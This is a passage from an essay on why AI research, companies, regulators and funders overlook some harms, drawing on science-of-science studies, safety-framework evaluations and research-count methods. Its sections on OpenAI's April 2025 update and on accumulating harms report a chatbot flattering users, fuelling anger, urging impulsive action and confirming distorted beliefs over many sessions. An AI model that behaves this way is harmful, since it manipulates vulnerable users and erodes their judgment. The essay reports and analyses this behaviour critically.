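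Both sides can explain why the other went wrong, but neither explanation helps an outsider find the important problems. The commenters are probably right that a theory without any feedback can go wrong for a long time before anyone notices. But experiments on current models may not reveal much about the kind of system Carol was worried about, one that can outwit its testers.

### Genes that nobody studies

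Gene research allows a cleaner test, because biologists have a nearly complete list of human genes and some evidence of which ones matter. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues tried to predict the number of papers about each gene from 430 physical, chemical and biological features, such as the gene's length and how abundant its products are in various tissues. They trained a statistical model on 90% of 12,948 genes, predicted the number of papers about each of the rest, and repeated this at least 400 times with different random splits.

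The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. Using just 15 of the features gave a correlation of 0.61, and biologists had already suspected that all 15 affected how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods. When the team added the number of papers on each gene's counterparts in other species, the correlation rose to 0.87. Genes discovered early also drew more attention. Those that scientists had reported on by 1991 made up 16% of the total but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

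The model also predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent on each gene, with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features that described known links to disease raised the correlation only to 0.73.

The popular genes are, to some extent, the important ones. Stoeger and colleagues found that the most studied genes are about three to five times as likely to show up in genetic studies of human traits, or to be ones that people can hardly do without. But they get 13 times as much attention as the least studied genes. These ratios measure different things, shares of genes and amounts of writing, so the gap between them doesn't show how much effort is misplaced. The neglected genes themselves are more persuasive evidence. Of all human genes, 27% had never been examined in a full paper, although data that would help someone plan an experiment already existed for 83% of these.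 Nobody had followed up the gene with the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis until shortly before the study.

Modern experiments can measure thousands of genes at once, which ought to expose the neglected ones. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) examines where those genes get dropped. Across 148 studies of gene activity, the experiments identified 18,295 genes, and the titles and abstracts named 161 of them. Abstracts have room for only a few genes, but the ones named were those that scientists had already studied far more than the rest. Later papers that cited the studies also named mostly well-studied genes. The experiments had therefore found the neglected genes, but researchers left them out somewhere between getting the results and writing them up.

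Since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have tended to get more citations, according to Richardson and colleagues, though for large-scale experiments the difference is too small to detect. Around the turn of the millennium such papers tended to get fewer, and researchers may still avoid obscure genes for fear of not being cited. The team had no data on other possible reasons, such as career prospects. The best yes-or-no predictor of whether authors would highlight a gene was whether a particular catalogue offered a plasmid for it (a ready-made ring of DNA for use in experiments).

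Richardson and colleagues built a tool to point out neglected genes, and an early version led them to one that nobody had studied in connection with ageing. This gene made them suspect that long genes become less active as animals age, which they then confirmed in several species. Two other groups published the same finding within about three months.

Researchers seem to keep this habit even when a problem is urgent. During the pandemic, *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reported that scientists were again neglecting genes that large-scale experiments had linked to the disease, unless those genes had already been studied for other reasons. It was too early to say how much any of those genes mattered.

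### Why caution pays

Researchers may also overlook important problems because cautious projects are a better bet for a steady career. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013, revised for a sociology journal in 2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans analyzed about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts that each mentioned at least two chemicals. They treated two chemicals in the same abstract as linked, then checked whether anyone had linked them before. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links were repeats. Over the same period, the number of untried links grew from 22 times the number of known ones to 188 times, yet the share of new links hardly changed. Most of the untried links are probably worthless, but the number of worthwhile ones presumably grew too.

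Foster and colleagues then asked whether novelty pays. If a scientist cares only about citations, the expected reward from a strategy S is

E(S) = p(S) × c(S)

where p(S) is the chance that the project ends in a publication and c(S) is the average number of citations if it does. Papers that only repeated known links averaged 8.38 citations, those with a new link between known chemicals 11.00, and those that introduced a new chemical 12.90. A new link is therefore worth trying only if its chance of success is at least 8.38 / 11.00, or 76%, of the safe project's chance. For a new chemical the figure is 65%. Foster and colleagues think the real chances are lower than that, which would make repetition the rational choice. They could not check, because failed projects leave no paper behind, so this part is an informed guess.

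Some scientists gamble anyway. Winners of 137 scientific prizes used the risky strategies more often than their colleagues did, which suggests that the hope of fame makes up for some of the missing citations. (There is no comparable list of people who gambled and lost.)

If this is right, a field can leave most of its territory unexplored even when every scientist in it behaves sensibly. In *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, from UChicago Medicine, Evans said that funders should reward whole groups, or support individual scientists independently of any one project, so that a failure hurts them less. Another scientist objected in Inside Science that step-by-step progress is sometimes worth more than disruption, but also complained that very little truly innovative research survives an NIH review panel of thirty established scientists.

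### How fields receive new ideas

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, followed 1,056,936 papers published in 2001 for 14 years. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and scored it higher if those journals had little in common. Only 11% of papers made any new pairing. The most novel 1% of papers in each field had 40% higher odds of being among the most cited 1%.

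The reward for novelty is small, because highly novel papers have about a 1.4% chance of becoming one of the most cited, instead of 1%. The reward also comes late. In their first three years, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited. They pulled ahead from the fourth year, and moderately novel papers took at least nine. Universities and funders often count citations over only two or three years, which is too soon for even the best of this work to look successful. Highly novel papers also appeared in less prominent journals, with an average impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles) 18% lower than that of comparable papers. It isn't clear whether more prominent journals rejected these papers or their authors didn't submit them there. Other research has found that journal reviewers favour novel manuscripts, but grant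 panels give novel proposals lower scores.

New ideas may also get less attention in large fields. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a subject produced more papers, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already highly cited, and the list of the 50 most cited changed less from year to year. New papers rarely became highly cited, and those that did seldom gained readers gradually. Chu and Evans's explanation is that nobody can read everything in a large field, so people fall back on the works everyone knows, and authors have to connect their own papers to those works to be noticed. Adding researchers to such a field may make its central ideas harder to displace.

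In their supplementary material, Chu and Evans admit that they can't rule out a more benign explanation. Researchers in a young field may try many directions and then settle on a fruitful one, which attracts more researchers. The field would then grow because they had settled, and settling may have been right.

### Questions that nobody can test yet

Researchers can also overlook a problem because their field has no way to judge work on it. Suppose a researcher is worried about a kind of AI system that nobody has built. She can't run an experiment on it, so she writes an argument instead. Reviewers in machine learning are used to measured results, and many can't tell a good argument of this kind from a bad one, so their safest choice is to reject both. Students then see that papers on the topic get rejected and choose another, which leaves nobody to work out how to test it.

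The commenter who defended easier problems also described this obstacle. The observation that nobody understands what goes on inside a large neural network doesn't give a researcher anything specific to do. An example of a specific task is making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, because a researcher can succeed or fail at it. A field turns vague problems into specific tasks by inventing methods. The commenter thinks this is the only way to make progress, but warns that whole subfields have grown up around vague problems and are full of dead ends.

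The same thing seems to happen elsewhere. In the gene study, a third of named genes lacked some of the basic measurements, often because standard methods had failed to detect their products. Researchers had published fewer papers about these genes. Stoeger and colleagues mention that mathematicians studied smooth curves almost exclusively for centuries and turned to infinitely rough ones only in the last fifty years or so.

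The standard of evidence is useful because a field that accepts every plausible argument can't discard the bad ones. Critics of decision theory make much the same complaint about early alignment research. A separate conference or journal seems better than lowering standards everywhere, because people who know the topic can then develop standards suited to it. Researchers in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, founded their own conference in 2013, and within a few years it was one of the three most influential in machine learning.

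### Questions between disciplines

Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers were more likely to become top-cited in other fields, but not necessarily in their own. People in a scientist's own field usually judge their work, so the readers who value a novel paper most may have no say in whether its author gets a job or a grant. Foster and colleagues found a related trend in biomedicine, where scientists increasingly preferred new links within a cluster of closely related chemicals to new links between clusters, after accounting for the opportunities available.

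Researchers are most likely to overlook problems that need two kinds of expertise. Chatbot developers have access to conversations and psychiatrists see patients, so neither group can learn much about AI-related delusions without the other. Philosophical problems in AI present a similar difficulty. One participant in the discussion of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* cited a philosopher who considered such problems important but saw little interest in the work among AI researchers. A philosopher who works on them anyway risks writing papers that AI researchers don't want and other philosophers regard as engineering.

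### Why simple ideas are found late

In that post, Dai argues that when researchers solve a safety problem that company leaders can see, they remove a reason for delay. The leaders may then deploy powerful AI sooner, while the problems they can't see are still unsolved. People had been discussing AI risk seriously for two or three decades, and Dai called it "crazy" that no one had yet written down such a simple argument.

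Not everyone agreed that the argument was new. One reader, whose reaction to the post was essentially "duh", pointed to Shlegeris's 2023 talk and said the argument applied a familiar idea from effective altruism, that the value of a person's work depends on what would have happened without it. But the person who picked the post out for wider attention on the site had never heard the argument before. Dai answered that an unwritten argument can't persuade anyone who isn't already acting on it, and that even those who are will act on it less well.

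Dai was also puzzled that people can build something as intricate as the general number field sieve, a method of factoring very large numbers that took a handful of specialists many difficult steps. How could they manage that and miss a step that almost anyone could have taken? A commenter offered this explanation:

- From any state of knowledge there are an enormous number of possible next steps, most of them difficult, and there is no reliable way to pick out the simple, useful ones.
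- Specialists choose a rough direction that suits their goals and try steps in that direction, most of which fail.
- There are far more directions than specialists, so nobody ever tries most of the steps, including many of the easy ones.

On this account, finding an easy step can be harder than taking a difficult one. The history of backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, fits this quite well. According to another commenter, its modern form existed by 1970, but nobody applied it to neural networks until 1982. The people who needed the method were not reading the literature that contained it.

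That explanation would fit any late discovery, and ideas look simpler once somebody has stated them. The gene studies suggest a cause that is more ordinary and easier to check. Those researchers had the neglected genes in their own results but didn't mention them. Many people in AI safety may likewise have thought of Dai's argument but not considered it worth writing up, since researchers get little credit for writing down what their colleagues already seem to know.

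### What carries over to AI research

Most of this evidence comes from biology, chemistry or science in general, but *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) studied AI. It traced the careers of more than 5,000 machine learning scientists over 20 years, before and after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet far outperformed its rivals at recognising images. Researchers had discussed such networks for decades, but most of the field thought them impractical to run and theoretically inelegant. After 2012 the leading conferences moved quickly towards them. Scientists who had been successful, or who belonged to established teams, changed direction more slowly. Scientists who stuck most closely to their earlier topics published more papers, but with less impact.

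In AI, too, past success can make people slow to take up something important. This may not hold in every field, since senior geologists accepted plate tectonics faster than junior ones did. Citations are also a poor guide here, because more researchers are available to cite a paper on a fashionable topic. Bao and colleagues checked for this and report that their result held. But they studied a change of method that most of the field eventually adopted, and an overlooked danger may never attract that many researchers.

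Some of the other findings probably carry over to AI. AI researchers probably favour questions that already have a released model, dataset or benchmark, much as biologists favour genes with a ready-made plasmid. The results on large fields are worrying for machine learning, which has grown very fast, though AI safety may still be small enough to escape the effect. Slow recognition could do more damage in AI than in most sciences. Highly novel papers took about four years to pull ahead, roughly the time since ChatGPT's release.

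The calculation about risky projects applies less well to alignment researchers. Many of them depend on short grants and post their work online, so citations matter less to them than whether a funder renews the grant. Wentworth's selection model is therefore more relevant to them, but he supports it with a story and no data. A funder could test the model by asking independent judges to rate how hard and how important each past applicant's problem was, without knowing how the project turned out, and then comparing the ratings with its renewals. If people working on hard, important problems lost their grants more often than people working on easy, unimportant ones, Wentworth would have a much stronger case.

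Stoeger and colleagues could count the genes that scientists had overlooked because the human genome gave them a nearly complete list of genes to check. Nobody has such a list of the problems AI might cause, so AI researchers can't count overlooked problems the same way.

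## Why companies, governments and funders overlook them

Companies choose what to test before they release an AI system, governments decide what the law requires of those companies, and funders choose which outside researchers get paid. If all of them ignore a problem, the few researchers who care about it will struggle to get data, money or an audience. Some of the causes are the same as in research, such as a preference for questions that are easy to work on. Others come from these organisations' customers, legal duties and fixed procedures.

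### Five pressures on what gets attention

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) tries to explain why the AI industry works on some harms and neglects others. It focuses mainly on deskilling (losing an ability by leaving the work to an AI system) and addiction to chatbots. Both get plenty of press attention, but developers' technical documents and papers at the leading AI conferences rarely mention either. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five connected reasons.

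Companies must obey the law, so they first address harms it already covers, such as discrimination and illegal content. OpenAI seems to have partly done this. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law required it, child exploitation material. They were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

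Companies also fix faults that put customers off. Users won't trust a chatbot that invents facts, and most would be uncomfortable with one that insulted them. But a company has little commercial reason to discourage users from becoming dependent on its chatbot, because dependent users keep coming back.

Less tangible harms are also easier to overlook. Anyone who checks the output can see a violent image, but a user may lose a skill over months without any single answer being at fault.

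Early progress is also easier on tangible harms. Researchers can collect examples, label them and train a detector, which gives academics something to publish and companies a way to build trust in their products. To measure dependence on AI, researchers would have to follow the same people through many conversations.

The fifth reason is industry's influence over academic research. AI companies have the money and the computing power, and they hire many researchers away from universities. Academics therefore spend much of their time testing or improving the companies' systems, and their choice of topics gradually shifts toward those systems.

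Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that this list relies heavily on their own perception, and they leave others to test it. Their findings fit some items better than others. They describe false information as fairly hard to identify, because checking a disputed claim can take a lot of work, yet it is one of the two most researched areas. Commercial incentives would explain this, since invented facts make a chatbot less useful. If so, these incentives may matter more than tangibility, though one example isn't enough to establish that.

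### How a list of risks narrows the search

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. Twelve companies have published one since a 2024 summit in Seoul. Most track two to four kinds of risk, usually from the same short list: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

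Once a risk is on the list, a company can write tests for it, set a threshold and make someone responsible. Without these, a problem that isn't on the list will probably delay a release only if somebody argues for the delay.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria that it adapts from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Among other things, it checks whether each company commits to searching for kinds of risk that nobody has listed, for example through open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of harms.

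| Part of the assessment | Lowest score | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 65 criteria | 8% (Cohere) | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |
| Identifying risks | 7% (Cohere, Microsoft, Naver) | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Identifying unknown risks | 0% (nine companies) | 0% | 10% at most |

On this scale, 10% means a company barely acknowledges the idea. Amazon and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, mention that red teaming may turn up new risks, and the chip maker NVIDIA says it may test for emerging ones. None of the twelve describes a process for finding such risks before release.

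Two companies, Meta and Cohere, did better at watching for new risks after release, each scoring 50%. Meta got its score for holding workshops to think through possible threats. But Meta starts its process for adding a new risk only when a model can carry out an entire threat scenario, so it could miss lesser harms.

OpenAI promised more in an early version of its framework, which set up a dedicated workstream to find new categories of risk. OpenAI admitted there that its existing list was "almost certainly not exhaustive."

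The scores cover only published promises. A company may search for unknown risks without promising to, and Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022. Anthropic also replaced its framework in February 2026, too late to affect the scores. SaferAI, the evaluator, had helped write G42's framework, which came third. None of this makes much difference to the result on unknown risks, where G42 scored about as badly as everyone else.

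The rules for adding a risk to the list can also keep obscure problems out. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI and Meta's criteria are that a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A slow harm that nobody knows how to measure would probably fail. Cohere excludes the risk that AI systems will act or copy themselves without human control, on the grounds that studies of it are immature. This policy keeps a company from having to investigate every rumoured risk, but research on an overlooked problem will nearly always be immature because hardly anyone has worked on it.

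### What the European Union asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a broader search. A company can sign the code to show that it is complying with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a signatory must go through the risk process before any major decision, such as releasing one of the most capable models in the EU or significantly updating it. The first stage is to identify the model's systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. In outline, the company has to:

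1. Compile a list of possible risks from several broad types, such as risks to public health or to fundamental rights, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains.
2. Consider four standard risks, which are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.
3. Write a scenario for each risk that it identifies, a duty that the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out alongside the rest of the code.

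The types are broad enough to include a problem that nobody has named before. Under the preamble, companies should also consider how fast people are adopting AI and how fast research is moving, which means looking beyond harms that have already happened. But the code is voluntary, and each company decides what to put on its list.

The definition of a systemic risk may also be too narrow. It covers only risks that come with the most advanced capabilities, so the independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. An older or cheaper chatbot can flatter its users just as well as an advanced one, so harm from flattery might not count.

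Regulators can also overlook a problem because nobody has time to look for it. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the same experts praised the staff of the AI Office, which oversees these rules, but warned that urgent deadlines took up all their time. They said it was "nobody's job" to scan the frontier of AI development and consider what it meant for the office's work, and recommended setting up a foresight unit to do this.

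### Why a longer list is not enough

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists unsolved problems at each stage of risk management. One is how to identify unknown risks, which existing techniques capture poorly. Engineers developed many of these techniques for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour, such as chemical plants, but a general-purpose AI model may do almost anything and end up in products its developer doesn't know about.

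Several groups have published large catalogues of AI risks, which help people avoid obvious gaps. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier research that these catalogues can seem more complete than they are. Databases of past incidents also have gaps, because they can't include kinds of incident that haven't happened yet. Many rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the most publicized events instead of the worst or most likely ones.

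They also criticise companies for paying more attention to what a model can do and how it tends to behave than to how people will use it. For instance, two companies could release the same model with different memory settings and expose their users to different risks.

The paper proposes no solutions. One of its contributors also worked on the SaferAI evaluation, so the two are not entirely independent. Ziosi and colleagues found few open problems in some areas, but they caution that people may understand those areas too poorly to say what the problems are.

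### The sycophancy update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

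OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their responses and making the highly rated ones more likely. For this update, it added ratings from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and made other changes, including better use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main rating signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' votes sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

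The company checked the model in several ways before releasing it:

- Standard tests, such as those of maths, coding and conversation, generally looked good.
- Safety tests focused mostly on whether a malicious user could cause harm, which has little to do with flattering an ordinary one.
- Expert staff spent time talking to the model, and some of them said that it felt slightly off.
- A small number of users tried it, and they seemed to like it.

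None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had people researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The managers therefore had to weigh some internal testers' unease against good test results and happy users, and they released the model. OpenAI later said that this was "the wrong call" and that the testers had noticed a problem its other measurements missed.

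Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, give a more critical account. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and opened a chat channel to discuss the problem. The accounts differ on whether staff had identified the problem or only sensed that something was wrong.

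In either case, the problem was well known outside that discussion. A researcher had described the risk in 2021, Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI had written guidelines instructing its models to avoid it. But OpenAI had no test for it that could stop a release.

OpenAI has since promised to add a test for sycophancy, and to let behaviour problems block a release even when it can't measure them precisely. The second promise is probably more important, because a sycophancy test won't detect other problems that nobody has named yet. But it will work only if managers are willing to hold back an update that users like because a few colleagues feel uneasy about it.

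### Harms that build up over time

Even a good test for sycophancy could miss some of the harm if it looks at one answer at a time. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) uses the term "trajectory neglect" for the tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a whole history of use. It argues that safety assessors tend to look for vivid catastrophes, single bad outputs or identifiable incidents, and so overlook harms that involve none of these.

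Their example is a person who repeateds asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, though, the chatbot keeps confirming the same story and learns which explanations the person accepts, until other explanations become hard to consider. A reviewer who read only one reply would probably approve it.

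Li and colleagues give three reasons why such harms are hard to see. A gradual loss of confidence or independence leaves no clear trace, unlike a dangerous answer, which can be copied and inspected. It is also hard to say what caused the change, since someone who becomes isolated while using a chatbot may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Before researchers can measure the harm, they have to decide which outcome to track, for how long and against what baseline, and an average may still hide a small group of people who are doing badly.

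A study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in late 2024 shows how hard it is to establish causes. The researchers recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This result justifies further study, but it doesn't show whether heavy use made people worse off or people who were already struggling used it more.

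OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from the week of the withdrawal, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The problem partly persisted after OpenAI recognised it. A Stanford psychiatrist whose laboratory helped test GPT-5, the less flattering model OpenAI released in August 2025, praised its individual answers but said it could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation.

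Li and colleagues argue for research into these harms and don't claim to have shown that they are common. Repeated use can also do people good, and they cite studies in which AI companions made users feel less lonely for a while. The comparison with social media suggests what to look for in chatbots, but the effects may differ. One drawback of tracking users for months is that it could require someone to analyse a great many private conversations.

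### Getting used to a problem

People can also stop noticing a problem they once recognised. In her 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase *normalisation of deviance* for the gradual process in which a group comes to accept something its own earlier standards would have ruled out, because nothing terrible has happened so far. Engineers had designed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets so that hot gas would not damage their rubber seals. From 1981 they found damaged seals on some recovered boosters, but the shuttle kept returning safely, and they gradually came to regard a certain amount of damage as an acceptable risk. In Vaughan's account, the people involved were mostly following the rules. In January 1986 the seals in one joint failed on a cold morning, and all seven people on board died.

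Something similar may have happened after the sycophancy update. OpenAI went back to the version from late March, which it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. It looked acceptable next to the version OpenAI had just withdrawn. The comparison with *Challenger* is imperfect, because Altman openly called the behaviour a fault and the episode took weeks rather than years.

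The way some companies judge risk makes this kind of drift more likely. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often assess a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's. If each model is only slightly riskier than the last, each can pass while the total risk keeps rising. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, now allows the company to justify a release partly on the grounds that it adds little risk compared with competitors' models. A company worried about losing ground to less careful rivals has an understandable reason to want such a rule, but if all companies adopt it, none will be measuring risk against a fixed standard.

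### What funders pay for

Research can also go undone because nobody with money wants it. In 2010 the sociologists Scott Frickel, David Hess and colleagues used the term *undone science* for research that campaigners or other members of the public consider worthwhile but that institutions leave unfunded, incomplete or ignored. An unanswered question counts as undone science only if someone outside those institutions wants the answer.

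Deskilling is a plausible example. Members of the public already worry that relying on chatbots will make them worse at thinking for themselves, yet Chalkidis and Søgaard found no paper on deskilling at the leading AI conferences they searched. The problem is only partly overlooked, because researchers elsewhere study the effects of chatbots on memory and critical thinking. But the people who build chatbots, and could change them, seem not to be studying it.

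Independent AI safety researchers depend on a small number of funders. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. By comparison, the UK AI Security Institute launched an alignment fund that July with £15 million, which had grown to about £27 million by February 2026, with OpenAI among the contributors. Nobody publishes complete figures for the field, and AI companies don't fully disclose what they spend on their own safety research, so we don't know exactly how concentrated the funding is.

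When one funder is this large, the problems it overlooks can go unstudied across the field. A researcher whose idea it turns down has few other places to apply, and others may not propose anything similar. Concentration can also help, because a large funder that takes an obscure problem seriously can pay the first few people to work on it without convincing anyone else.

A funder's published priorities work rather like a company's list of risks. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call named 21 research areas, most of which involved experiments on existing kinds of neural networks. Funders can see progress on such work fairly quickly, as in Wentworth's model of how researchers on hard problems drop out. But the list also included conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and ambitious new approaches to aligning systems far more capable than people, so the funder doesn't seem to have wanted only easy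 results. The call is less suited to someone whose problem fits none of the 21 areas and who would first need several months to work out how to state it.

A different concern with company money is that the company may control the research it pays for, as happened with leaded petrol. OpenAI's contribution to the British fund is much less worrying, because a government institute runs the fund and there are other donors. Even so, a fund for alignment research will not pay for a study of whether people should use chatbots less.

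### Seeing a problem and having no reason to act

Some OpenAI employees had worried about emotionally vulnerable users years before the sycophancy update. In 2020 the app Replika was using OpenAI's technology to let people create chatbot friends, and many people fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology responded to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues shared her concern, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told the New York Times that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

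This doesn't mean OpenAI as a whole saw the problem and ignored it. The employees who foresaw the harm may not have been the ones who approved updates in 2025, and the managers may not have connected a dispute about companion apps with ChatGPT's tone.

A better way to tell ignorance from a lack of incentive is to look at what decision-makers do once they clearly understand a problem. If they fix it promptly, they probably just didn't know about it before, but if they leave it alone, or weaken the fix when it becomes expensive, they probably lack an incentive to act.

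OpenAI's behaviour after April 2025 suggests some of each. The company sped up its work on tests for sycophancy, and its new default model in August pushed back against delusional thinking, but some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Altman announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. He may have been right, since a chatbot can be friendly without endorsing delusions. Still, the company had a measurable target for growth, and the newspaper reported no comparable target for users' wellbeing.

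A foresight unit could help the EU's AI Office, whose staff lack the time to look for overlooked problems. It would help much less at a company that has already found a problem and decided that ignoring it is cheaper than fixing it. Fines or lawsuits are more likely to work there because they make ignoring the problem more expensive. In August 2025, two parents sued OpenAI over the death of their teenage son, who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

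Incentives also affect what an organisation notices, because people measure what they have a reason to care about. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. It did not study users' emotional attachment to the chatbot until the autumn of 2024, and before then it had no study of its own on whether frequent use was good for them.

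## Measuring what a field studies and what it leaves out

Anyone looking for overlooked problems should first find out what people already work on. Without a complete list of the problems AI might cause, they have to start from a partial one and allow for its gaps. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a list of possible problems.
2. Choose a body of work to examine, such as conference papers, government policies or a funder's grants.
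3. Decide which problem on the list, if any, each item is about.
4. Count the items for each problem and work out their share of the total.
5. Do the same with a second source, written by people with different interests, and compare the two.

People may have good reasons to ignore a problem, so it is worth comparing how often different groups mention it. A problem deserves a closer look if one group hardly mentions it and another, with nothing to gain from exaggerating, mentions it often.

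### Choosing a list

The MIT AI Risk Repository combines earlier lists of AI risks. Its March 2025 version sorts more than 700 risks from 65 documents into seven domains and 24 narrower categories, according to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). Unfair discrimination is the most common category, appearing in 63% of the documents. The least common, at 3% each, are AI welfare (whether AI systems could themselves be wronged) and multi-agent risk (what might go wrong when AI systems interact). Both are worth following up, but these figures only measure how many of the documents mention each risk, not how many people work on it.

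Broad categories can also hide gaps. The repository's category "overreliance and unsafe use" would presumably cover deskilling, addiction and delusions, so a researcher could find plenty of papers in it even if none were about delusions. Before counting papers, it is safer to split any category that contains several different harms.

### What AI researchers publish

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) is the largest recent count, covering 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences are on machine learning or AI in general, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. A cheap language model sorted each paper by title and abstract into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, with instructions to choose safety or ethics when the choice was unclear. A second model, given longer instructions, then read the 8,374 papers in the safety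 and ethics groups more carefully. It removed those that treated safety or ethics as a side issue and recorded the subject, methods and evidence of the rest. Using the longer instructions only on these 8,374 papers cut the cost by about 81%.

Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. By this definition, the number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Three subjects made up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red teaming, and training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers were mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks, although these subjects concern some of the dangers that safety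 researchers warn about most often. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, and about 1% studied people.

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro ran a sample through a model from a different company. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage, but only 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough to count. One of the authors then judged all 131 disagreements and sided with the original label in 73% of them. Reviewing only the disagreements is a sensible use of a small amount of human time, though it can't catch mistakes that both models make.

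A topic's share of papers can mislead when the field is growing fast. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason and act, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and Silva and Oduro write that it almost disappeared. But those percentages work out to about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, so the topic stayed about the same size while the field grew. A count should therefore include the number of papers as well as the share.

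Chalkidis and Søgaard used a simpler method, searching titles and abstracts for keywords. Among roughly 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025, they found more than 2,000 on safety but only 10 on harms to users' thinking or mental health. The search could have missed relevant papers, since one about lonely users growing attached to a chatbot might contain none of the keywords, such as "emotional", "over-reliance" and "addictive". There were also too many papers to check the results by hand. But even if the search missed nine out of ten relevant papers, the true number would be about 100, or 0.6% of the total. Keyword searching is good enough to show a gap this large, though it would be much less reliable for ranking two subjects with similar counts.

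### Why two counts of safety research disagree

Safety made up 6.4% of papers in 2025 by one count and about 12% by the other. Someone arguing about whether safety is neglected could quote whichever figure suited them. The counts differ in the conferences covered, the method of classifying papers and the definition of safety. Silva and Oduro's figures allow a rough estimate of how much each difference matters.

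| Change to the 6.4% count, each made separately | Resulting share in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Leave out the three ethics conferences | 6.4% |
| Leave out AAAI, a large general AI conference | 7.6% at most |
| Put back papers that treat safety as a side issue | About 8% |
| Add all the ethics papers | 12.4% |

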